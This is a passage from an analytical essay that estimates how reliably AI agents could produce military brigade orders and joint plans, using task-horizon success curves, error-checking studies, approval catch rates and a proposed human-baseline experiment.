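| Check, then the same agent tries again | 13% | 65% |
| Check, then an officer repairs the error | 80% | 90% |

Measured gains from automated checking vary just as widely. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find mistakes in agents' runs and used it to pick the best of several attempts at each task. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a test of work in a computer terminal, from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repairs, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biology data analysis. This cut failures by 46%, 10% and 6%, respectively. The best of the much larger general-purpose models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. A brigade that asks a leading chatbot to review its order shouldn't assume it will catch 80% of mistakes.

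The record of a failed run often contains the evidence a checker needs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI annotator read 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The annotator judged that an independent reviewer who read the ignored evidence could have caught 74% of the failures. This is an estimate, since Wang and colleagues did not rerun any of the tasks with a reviewer. In the actual runs, something flagged a problem 31% of the time, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it.

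The timing of the check matters too. Errors entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run and became visible a median of 67% of the run's length later. In a 23-hour brigade order, that would mean an error around the fourth hour and fifteen more hours of work built on it. A final review could catch the error, but the staff would have little time left to redo the work. Checking the mission analysis before the commander gives guidance would take the same effort and avoid most of the rework.

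Checks also produce false alarms. Suppose a check flags 80% of wrong steps and 5% of right ones. Over fifty steps at 99% accuracy, it would flag an average of 0.4 wrong steps and 2.5 right ones, so about six of every seven alarms would be false. Section chiefs who learn this may stop reading the alarms, and the catch rate would then fall well below 80%.

### Choosing a model for the data

| Available data | Suitable calculation | Main risk |
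|---|---|---|
| A count of similar products and a measured pass rate for them | p^n | Using a rate from a different level of detail |
| Logs that mark each step right or wrong | Accuracy after a right step, to the power n, plus recoveries | Treating every error as fatal |
| Total human hours and a horizon, but no step records | Half-life | Treating the result as precise at 99% |
| The human time of one coherent task, with a horizon and slope | METR's curve, used once | Multiplying the result across parts of a project |
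| Repeated runs of the same tasks | Share of tasks with mixed results | Assuming that a retry is an independent attempt |

Logs are the most trustworthy evidence because they record how errors follow one another. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a Markov chain to agents' logs. In this model, the chance of each next state depends only on the current one, until the run ends in success or failure. The fitted chains matched the data for all seven agent frameworks tested. Software that stores every tool call would give a staff much of the data it needs, but someone would still have to mark which steps were wrong.

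Most staffs will have only human times and a published curve, but they can still calculate a range. The three officers' document consists of jobs of one, four, three and two hours, which an agent on the 40-hour curve completes with probabilities of 95%, 87%, 89% and 92%. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all four jobs succeed is the product, 67%. If the failures always fall on the same documents, the chance is that of the job most likely to fail, 87%. The half-life model gives 84% for ten hours of work, and METR's curve gives 75% if the whole document counts as one ten-hour task.

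Without evidence that failures tend to occur together, 67% is the safer figure to plan with. The true rate could be even lower if handovers are bad, because the four probabilities assume that each job starts from correct inputs and clear instructions.

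## A worked conversion: one brigade order and one joint plan

The three officers' document had only four jobs, so converting it took a few lines of arithmetic. A brigade order has dozens, and many of the numbers behind them are assumptions. In this example, a brigade receives its division's order 72 hours before an operation starts and writes its own order with nine annexes.

| Input | Value | Source or assumption |
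|---|---|---|
| Planning time | 24 hours | One third of 72, under the U.S. Army rule |
| Share of time for each block of steps | 30%, 20%, 30%, 20% | U.S. Army |
| Planning team | 14 people | The student staff in Small Wars Journal |
| Share of the time people really work on the order | 70% | Self-reports from the 1998 helicopter battalion staff |
| Receipt of mission | 1 hour | The brigade in the Modern War Institute account sent its warning order within an hour |
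| Comparison and approval | 1 hour each | Assumed |
| Courses of action | 3 | Assumed |
| Critical events in each wargame | 5 | Assumed |

Fourteen is a plausible size for the team. According to the U.S. Army staff guide, a planning team typically includes someone from each warfighting function. Two officers for each of the six functions, plus a plans officer and an executive officer, make 14. If everyone worked all 24 hours, they would spend 336 person-hours, and 70% of that is about 235.

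### The conversion table

| MDMP step | Elapsed hours | Person-hours, at most | Steps that pass the three tests | Longest chain, in steps | Main type of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | 1.0 | 14 | 4 | 3 | Extraction |
| 2. Mission analysis | 6.2 | 87 | 17 | 6 | Mixed; ten of 17 are judgment |
| 3. Course of action development | 4.8 | 67 | 14 | 6 | Judgment |
| 4. Course of action analysis | 5.2 | 73 | 15 | 5 | Judgment, some calculation |
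| 5. Course of action comparison | 1.0 | 14 | 2 | 2 | Judgment |
| 6. Course of action approval | 1.0 | 14 | 2 | 2 | Commander's judgment |
| 7. Orders production | 4.8 | 67 | 11 | 3 | Extraction from approved products |
| Total | 24.0 | 336 | 65 | 27 | |

The guide lists six sub-steps for receipt of mission. Alerting the staff and gathering maps have no output that anyone could judge, so only four count: the updated running estimates, the planning timeline, the commander's initial guidance and the warning order. Mission analysis still has 17 steps, as in the earlier count.

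The guide also lists six sub-steps for course of action development: assessing the situation, generating options, arraying forces, refining the concept, assigning headquarters, and preparing the sketch and statement. The staff does the first two once and the other four for each of the three courses of action, which makes 14 steps. The wargames add one result per critical event. Comparison produces a scored matrix and a recommendation, and approval produces a decision and a warning order. Orders production consists of the main body, nine annexes, and a check that they all agree.

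The chain column counts the steps that have to follow one another. For example, the staff can wargame the three courses of action separately, but within each wargame the result of an event depends on where the previous event left the units.

These counts give a rough check on the work in each step. If the 27 steps in the chain fill all 24 hours, each takes 53 minutes on average. The 235 hours of work, spread over 65 steps, come to 3.6 hours per step, so about four officers must take part in the average step. One officer alone would need 3.6 hours for it if the four had divided the work, or as little as 53 minutes if the other three were mostly listening. No published record of a staff shows which figure is closer.

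### Checking the table against real staffs

The student staff spent about five hours on mission analysis, compared with 6.2 in the table. The students had their commander's guidance from the start, so their time doesn't include receipt of mission. They used at most 70 person-hours, compared with 87 in the table.

The guide's 25% reserve for contingencies could explain the gap. It would cut the first two steps to 5.4 hours, leaving 4.4 hours for mission analysis after an hour for receipt of mission. The students' five hours lie between the two figures.

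That agreement is weak support because it comes from only one staff. In a March research note, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of single timed attempts at its tasks fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. If staffs vary as much as METR's engineers do, a five-hour result could come from a job that typically takes anywhere from under two hours to 15 hours.

In the table, course of action development ends at hour 12 and orders production starts after hour 19. The captains' staff in the brigade with AI tools had a draft order before hour 13, so it began writing nearly seven hours earlier than the table shows. It may have shortened the wargame, or run it with a draft order already written. Real staffs overlap these steps, so the boundaries between rows are approximate.

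### Four readings of the same order

Two versions of the success curve bracket the evidence.

The *benchmark curve* combines a horizon of 40 hours, the work-week figure that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5's slope of 0.81. The *workplace curve* has a horizon of 3 hours and a slope of 0.7, which are round figures between two estimates from OpenAI's October rates. Those rates give a horizon of 2.2 hours and a slope of 0.66 as they stand, or about 3.5 hours and 0.76 if 15% of the requests were impossible.

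Neither curve is based on staff work. In the formal definition used by Fithian and Nguyen, a horizon exists only relative to a particular collection of tasks, and nobody has put a brigade order into such a collection. Each percentage below therefore holds only if planning is as hard for an agent as software or research work that takes a human the same amount of time.

| Reading | Human time | Benchmark curve | Workplace curve |
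|---|---|---|---|
| All person-hours as one task | 235 to 336 h | 15–19% | About 4% |
| The whole order as one task | 24 h | 60% | 19% |
| Each MDMP step as a task | 1 to 6.2 h | 82% for the longest step | 38% for the longest step |
| Each product as a task | 53 min to 3.6 h | 88–96% for an average product | 47–70% for an average product |

The first two rows give the chance of getting the whole order right, and the last two give the chance of getting one piece right. To compare them, an evaluator has to combine the chances for the pieces. On the benchmark curve, all seven MDMP steps succeed 43% of the time if their failures are unrelated. If the failures always fall on the same orders, all seven succeed 82% of the time, which is the chance that the longest step succeeds. On the workplace curve, the corresponding figures are under 1% and 38%.

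The estimated chance of getting all 65 products right varies too widely to use. If failures are unrelated, it is 5% for the easy version (53 minutes per product on the benchmark curve) and 0.02% for the 3.6-hour version. If failures all occur together, it is 96% and 88%. As with the chained steps earlier, multiplying success rates from the curve across one project doesn't work.

The 235 hours in the top row have a different weakness. According to METR's March note, no task in its older collection took a person more than 30 hours. The November collection from Kinniment and colleagues has longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates.

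### The reading that fits the coherence rule

METR's coherence rule rules out the person-hour reading, because different officers can do much of the work without talking to one another. For example, one officer can list the division's constraints while another counts trucks.

The 24-hour reading also breaks the rule by treating a team's hours as one person's. Those hours are a time budget that depends on how much notice the brigade gets. With 48 hours' notice it would have only 16 hours, and the benchmark curve would give an agent a 68% chance of success instead of 60% on the same problem.

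The product reading splits the planning too finely. Some products, such as the movement table and the list of specified tasks, stand alone. But splitting a wargame into separate events, as this reading does, would take most of the work of the wargame itself.

The best place to cut is at the commander's approvals, provided that the staff also separates out the jobs that stand alone. An approved mission statement with planning guidance is short, and the next group can start from it without asking how the staff arrived at it. The guide supports a cut there too, since it requires the staff to finish every sub-step of mission analysis before starting on courses of action. (It also allows staffs to go back as they learn more, so the cut isn't perfectly clean.)

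Three stretches of work remain:

| Stretch | Ends with | Elapsed hours | Benchmark curve | Workplace curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission and mission analysis | Approved mission statement and guidance | 7.2 | 80% | 35% |
| Developing, wargaming and comparing courses of action | The commander's choice | 11.0 | 74% | 29% |
| Orders production | The signed order | 4.8 | 85% | 42% |

The middle stretch is the longest, and it is hard to divide. If an officer finds in the wargame that the reserve can't reach the bridge in time, he or she has to change the course of action, and the change may expose a flank the staff thought was safe. The task-horizon equivalent of the brigade order is therefore about 11 hours, with a wide margin of error.

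The estimate could be as low as 5.2 hours if the staff can hand a finished course of action to the wargame and never reopen it. It could be much higher because several people work together during the 11 hours. In the captains' brigade, the plans officer built the concepts at the map with the commander and the operations officer. Three people for 11 hours at 70% comes to 23 hours of work, and one planner doing all of it might need that long. As the estimate rises from 5.2 to 23 hours, the success rate falls from 84% to 61% on the benchmark curve and from 40% to 19% on the workplace curve.

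The upper figure is close to the brigade's 24 hours only by coincidence, since the planner's problem wouldn't shrink with the warning time.

An agent doesn't have to do the middle stretch. The captains did not use their tools for course of action development, the commander's intent, the choice of the decisive operation, the acceptance of risk, or the signature. If officers keep the whole middle stretch, the longest piece left for an agent is the 7.2 hours up to the mission analysis briefing. Much of that is extraction and calculation that other agents could do separately.

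### What the approvals are worth

An approval is also a check, and having a good check matters more than anything else in the process. The table below gives the chance that all three stretches come out right, assuming their failures are independent. The catch rate is the share of bad results that the commander and staff notice and fix before going on.

| Catch rate at each approval | Benchmark curve | Workplace curve |
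|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 4% |
| 40% | 68% | 23% |
| 80% | 88% | 66% |

On the workplace curve, an agent gets an average of 1.9 of the three stretches wrong, so at an 80% catch rate the officers repair about one and a half stretches per order. They would be redoing roughly half of the planning during the 24 hours, and the staff might have been better off planning without the agent. On the benchmark curve, the officers repair about half a stretch per order.

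Nobody has measured what share of errors people catch at a commander's briefing. It probably depends on who has read the product beforehand. In the captains' account, section chiefs caught the tools' errors because they refused to treat the output as validated. A commander who saw only the slides would have had little chance of spotting a phase line on the wrong side of a river.

Before any of this, the guide suggests a confirmation brief within ten minutes of receiving the division's order, in which each staff section names its major tasks and constraints in a minute or two. Ten minutes with 14 people takes 2.3 person-hours, less than 1% of the total. An agent's list of extracted tasks would be ready by then or soon after, and the sections could check it against what they had just said. Catching an error in the first hour, rather than at the decision briefing, could keep it from spoiling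 18 hours of work.

The brigade's executive officer also used AI as a checker, but he had it write pointed questions for the synchronization meeting, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main effort breaches 30 minutes early. The tool didn't have to be right for this to help, because a poor question takes up a minute of the meeting and a good one may expose a gap that an approval would have missed.

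### Which input moves the answer most

The starting point for the sensitivity analysis is the 11-hour middle stretch on the benchmark curve, which gives 74%. Each row changes one thing.

| Input | Change | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one task | From the wargame alone (5.2 h) to all hours worked (235 h) | 84% to 19% |
| Kind of curve | From benchmark to workplace | 74% to 29% |
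| Hours of the middle stretch for one planner | 5.2 h to 23 h | 84% to 61% |
| Error in the benchmark horizon | 2.3 times longer or shorter | 85% to 59% |
| Planner from outside the brigade | Needs twice as long | 62% |
| Slope | 1.0 to 0.6 | 78% to 68% |

The choice of unit changes the answer by 65 percentage points, more than any other input. But the coherence rule mostly determines that choice, since there is no good reason to treat 235 hours of divisible work as one task. Once the rule has excluded the extremes, the type of curve matters most, changing the answer by 45 points. The factor of 2.3 for errors in METR's human times, which comes from ErnestScribbler, changes it by 26 points. The slope hardly matters at 50% to 80% success, but it would matter most at 99%.

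The table omits headcount because headcount does not directly affect the middle stretch. With 20 people instead of 14, the brigade would have up to 480 person-hours and the top reading would fall from 15% to 12%, but the commander, plans officer and operations officer would still have the same problem to solve.

On the benchmark curve, raising the chance of success on an 11-hour task from 74% to 80% requires a 50% horizon of about 60 hours, which is two months away if horizons double every 3.6 months. On the workplace curve, an 80% chance requires a 50% horizon of 80 hours, 27 times the present figure. The two OpenAI data points suggest a doubling time of about five months, which would put that two years away. That is probably optimistic, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success hardly grew between March and October. The two estimates of when an agent could plan the middle stretch reliably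 therefore differ by nearly two years. The gap comes from the type of work and how people judge it, so timing staffs more precisely wouldn't close it.

For an officer deciding today, it seems best to use the benchmark curve for products that someone can check and the workplace curve for the rest. Checkable products account for most of receipt of mission and orders production, and seven of the 17 steps in mission analysis. Under this rule, an agent has an 85% chance of producing the order from an approved course of action and a 29% chance of producing the course of action itself.

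### A joint plan

The same method produces numbers without much meaning when applied to a joint contingency plan. Suppose a combatant command spends a year on the plan with a core team of 14, the size used for the brigade. The earlier estimates of the time one planner spends on the plan that year ranged from 260 to 1,872 hours.

| | Light use of the year | Middle case | Heavy use of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
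| Person-hours for 14 planners | 3,640 | 9,700 | 26,200 |
| Success on the benchmark curve | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Taken at face value, the middle case means that an agent working alone would produce an acceptable war plan about once in 85 attempts. That figure should not be believed, because METR's curve falls off slowly at long task lengths and no data exist there to correct it. The half-life model, with the same 40-hour horizon, puts the chance of success in even the lightest case at less than one in a trillion trillion. For a brigade order counted as a 24-hour task, the two models differ only moderately (60% on METR's curve, 66% on the half-life model), but for the joint plan the result depends entirely on which formula is used.

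Splitting the joint plan into separate tasks at each approval doesn't fix the method. If the Secretary of Defense reviews the plan four times, each of the five stretches takes a planner about 139 hours in the middle case, and on the benchmark curve an agent has a 27% chance of completing each one. But an assumption approved at one review may last only until the next, so the stretches can't be treated as separate tasks.

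The hours in a joint plan also differ in kind, because planners spend part of the time waiting for other organizations. In an example from the Army guide, a division commander assumes that a combined arms battalion can arrive from the United States within 30 days. That assumption depends on the battalion's preparation, loading and travel time, usable ports and airfields, the weather, and the enemy's actions. In a joint plan, separate organizations have most of that information. To use invented figures, a planner might spend two hours writing the question and using the replies, and wait three weeks in between. An agent would have a 92% chance of doing the two-hour job on the benchmark curve, or 57% on the workplace curve, but it would still wait three weeks.

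The method needs the time one person takes to do the task, and a joint plan has no such time. No single planner has ever written a theater war plan, or could, because nobody has the necessary knowledge and access. There is also no clear way to score the plan, since the war may never come. An evaluator can at most convert jobs inside the plan that have a defined start and finish, such as a fuel estimate for one phase or a draft list of assumptions for the next review. The method works for those jobs as it does for the brigade order, but adding up their times doesn't give a time for the whole plan.

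### A human baseline for staff work

The brigade conversion depends on four numbers that nobody has measured: how long one planner needs to make a product, how well agents do on planning tasks, how often officers catch a bad product, and whether an agent performs worse when a staff splits the work into pieces. One modest experiment could measure all four.

The study would start with a fixed set of planning tasks from one invented scenario. Ten would be enough for a pilot: four that take about two hours, such as a movement table; four that take about eight, such as an enemy assessment; and two that take about 24, such as developing and wargaming a course of action. Every participant would get the same packet, with the division's order, the manuals, the running estimates and the commander's guidance. The organizers would freeze the scenario, because one officer needs three working days for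 a 24-hour task and a real enemy would move in that time.

Four officers would do each task alone, and four teams of three would do it together. Comparing the two groups would show whether a team's hours add up to one person's hours or mostly overlap, which the conversion table left open. The organizers should ask everyone to finish as quickly as they can, since staffs tend to fill whatever time they have. They should also record how long failed attempts lasted instead of dropping them.

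Using four officers per task is a compromise between precision and officer time. METR's note models single attempts as scattered around the true time with a standard deviation of 0.78 on a natural logarithmic scale. With four successful attempts, 80% of the averages would fall within a factor of about 1.65 of the true time. Nine attempts would reduce the factor to 1.4 but take more than twice as much officer time. An expert's guess is within a factor of four 80% of the time, so four officers per task would give much better estimates than the present ones if officers' times vary about as much as engineers'.

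| Part of the pilot | Calculation | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Single officers | 88 hours of tasks × 4 | 352 |
| Teams of three, taking half as long | 44 × 3 × 4 | 528 |
| Grading 80 human products and 60 agent products | 140 × 2 graders × 1 hour | 280 |
| Total | | 1,160 |

The total is 29 person-weeks, or about what two staff groups of 14 students work in a week. Timing four full staffs of 14 through a 24-hour process would take another 1,344 person-hours, so it can wait until the small teams have shown whether the tasks work.

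The graders are the hardest part to get right. They should be experienced officers who don't know whether a person, a team or an agent wrote the product, and two of them should mark each product independently. The staff-college agents couldn't draw maps, which would immediately identify their work, so the organizers would have to give everyone the same base graphics and put all the text into one template. It would also help to ask the graders to guess who wrote each product, because the test isn't blind if they guess much better than chance.

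Graders should mainly ask whether they would issue the product as it stands, a standard much like the one Hong and colleagues used at Epoch AI. Officers already have terms for the criteria. Pitts expects a course of action to be feasible, acceptable, suitable and complete. Grading this way keeps a product that was quick to write but thin from scoring well. Pitts watched a British battle group commander give an order that consisted entirely of intent, with graphics to match, which can't have taken long to write. Both of his tank companies attacked within the intent, but separately, and the enemy defeated one after the other. In an experiment that measured only time, the order would have counted as a success.

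Graders should mark the human products as strictly as the agents'. If officers working alone produce something that can be issued unchanged only 70% of the time, an agent has to beat 70%, not 100%, and an agent at 60% is 10 points behind instead of 40.

To measure the catch rate, the organizers could plant ten errors, like those the captains' section chiefs caught, in an otherwise sound order. They would count how many a section chief finds in 30 minutes and how many a commander finds at a briefing, then replace the 40% and 80% in the approvals table with the measured figures. Giving officers the same orders without planted errors would show how often they raise false alarms.

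Agents would attempt each task six times, as in METR's evaluations, and would also do the two long tasks in pieces, with an approved product at each cut. If agents complete all the pieces more often than they complete the whole task, cutting at approvals helps even without counting the value of the check. The results could also be used for the diagnostic that Fithian and Nguyen recommend for new benchmarks, which plots each task's difficulty for AI against the time it takes humans. If an eight-hour enemy assessment were far harder for agents than an eight-hour logistics estimate, human hours would be a poor unit for staff work, and it would be better to know this before buying software based on a time horizon.

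A last group could work with agents, since most staffs will work that way. METR piloted such a design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigning participants to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and giving each person eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

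METR could score the script at any moment by its running time. A course of action has no such measure, but the organizers could save each team's draft every two hours and have the graders mark them in random order. That would produce a curve of quality over time for officers with and without an agent, and show how much of a staff's 24 hours goes into a plan that was already good enough at hour 12.
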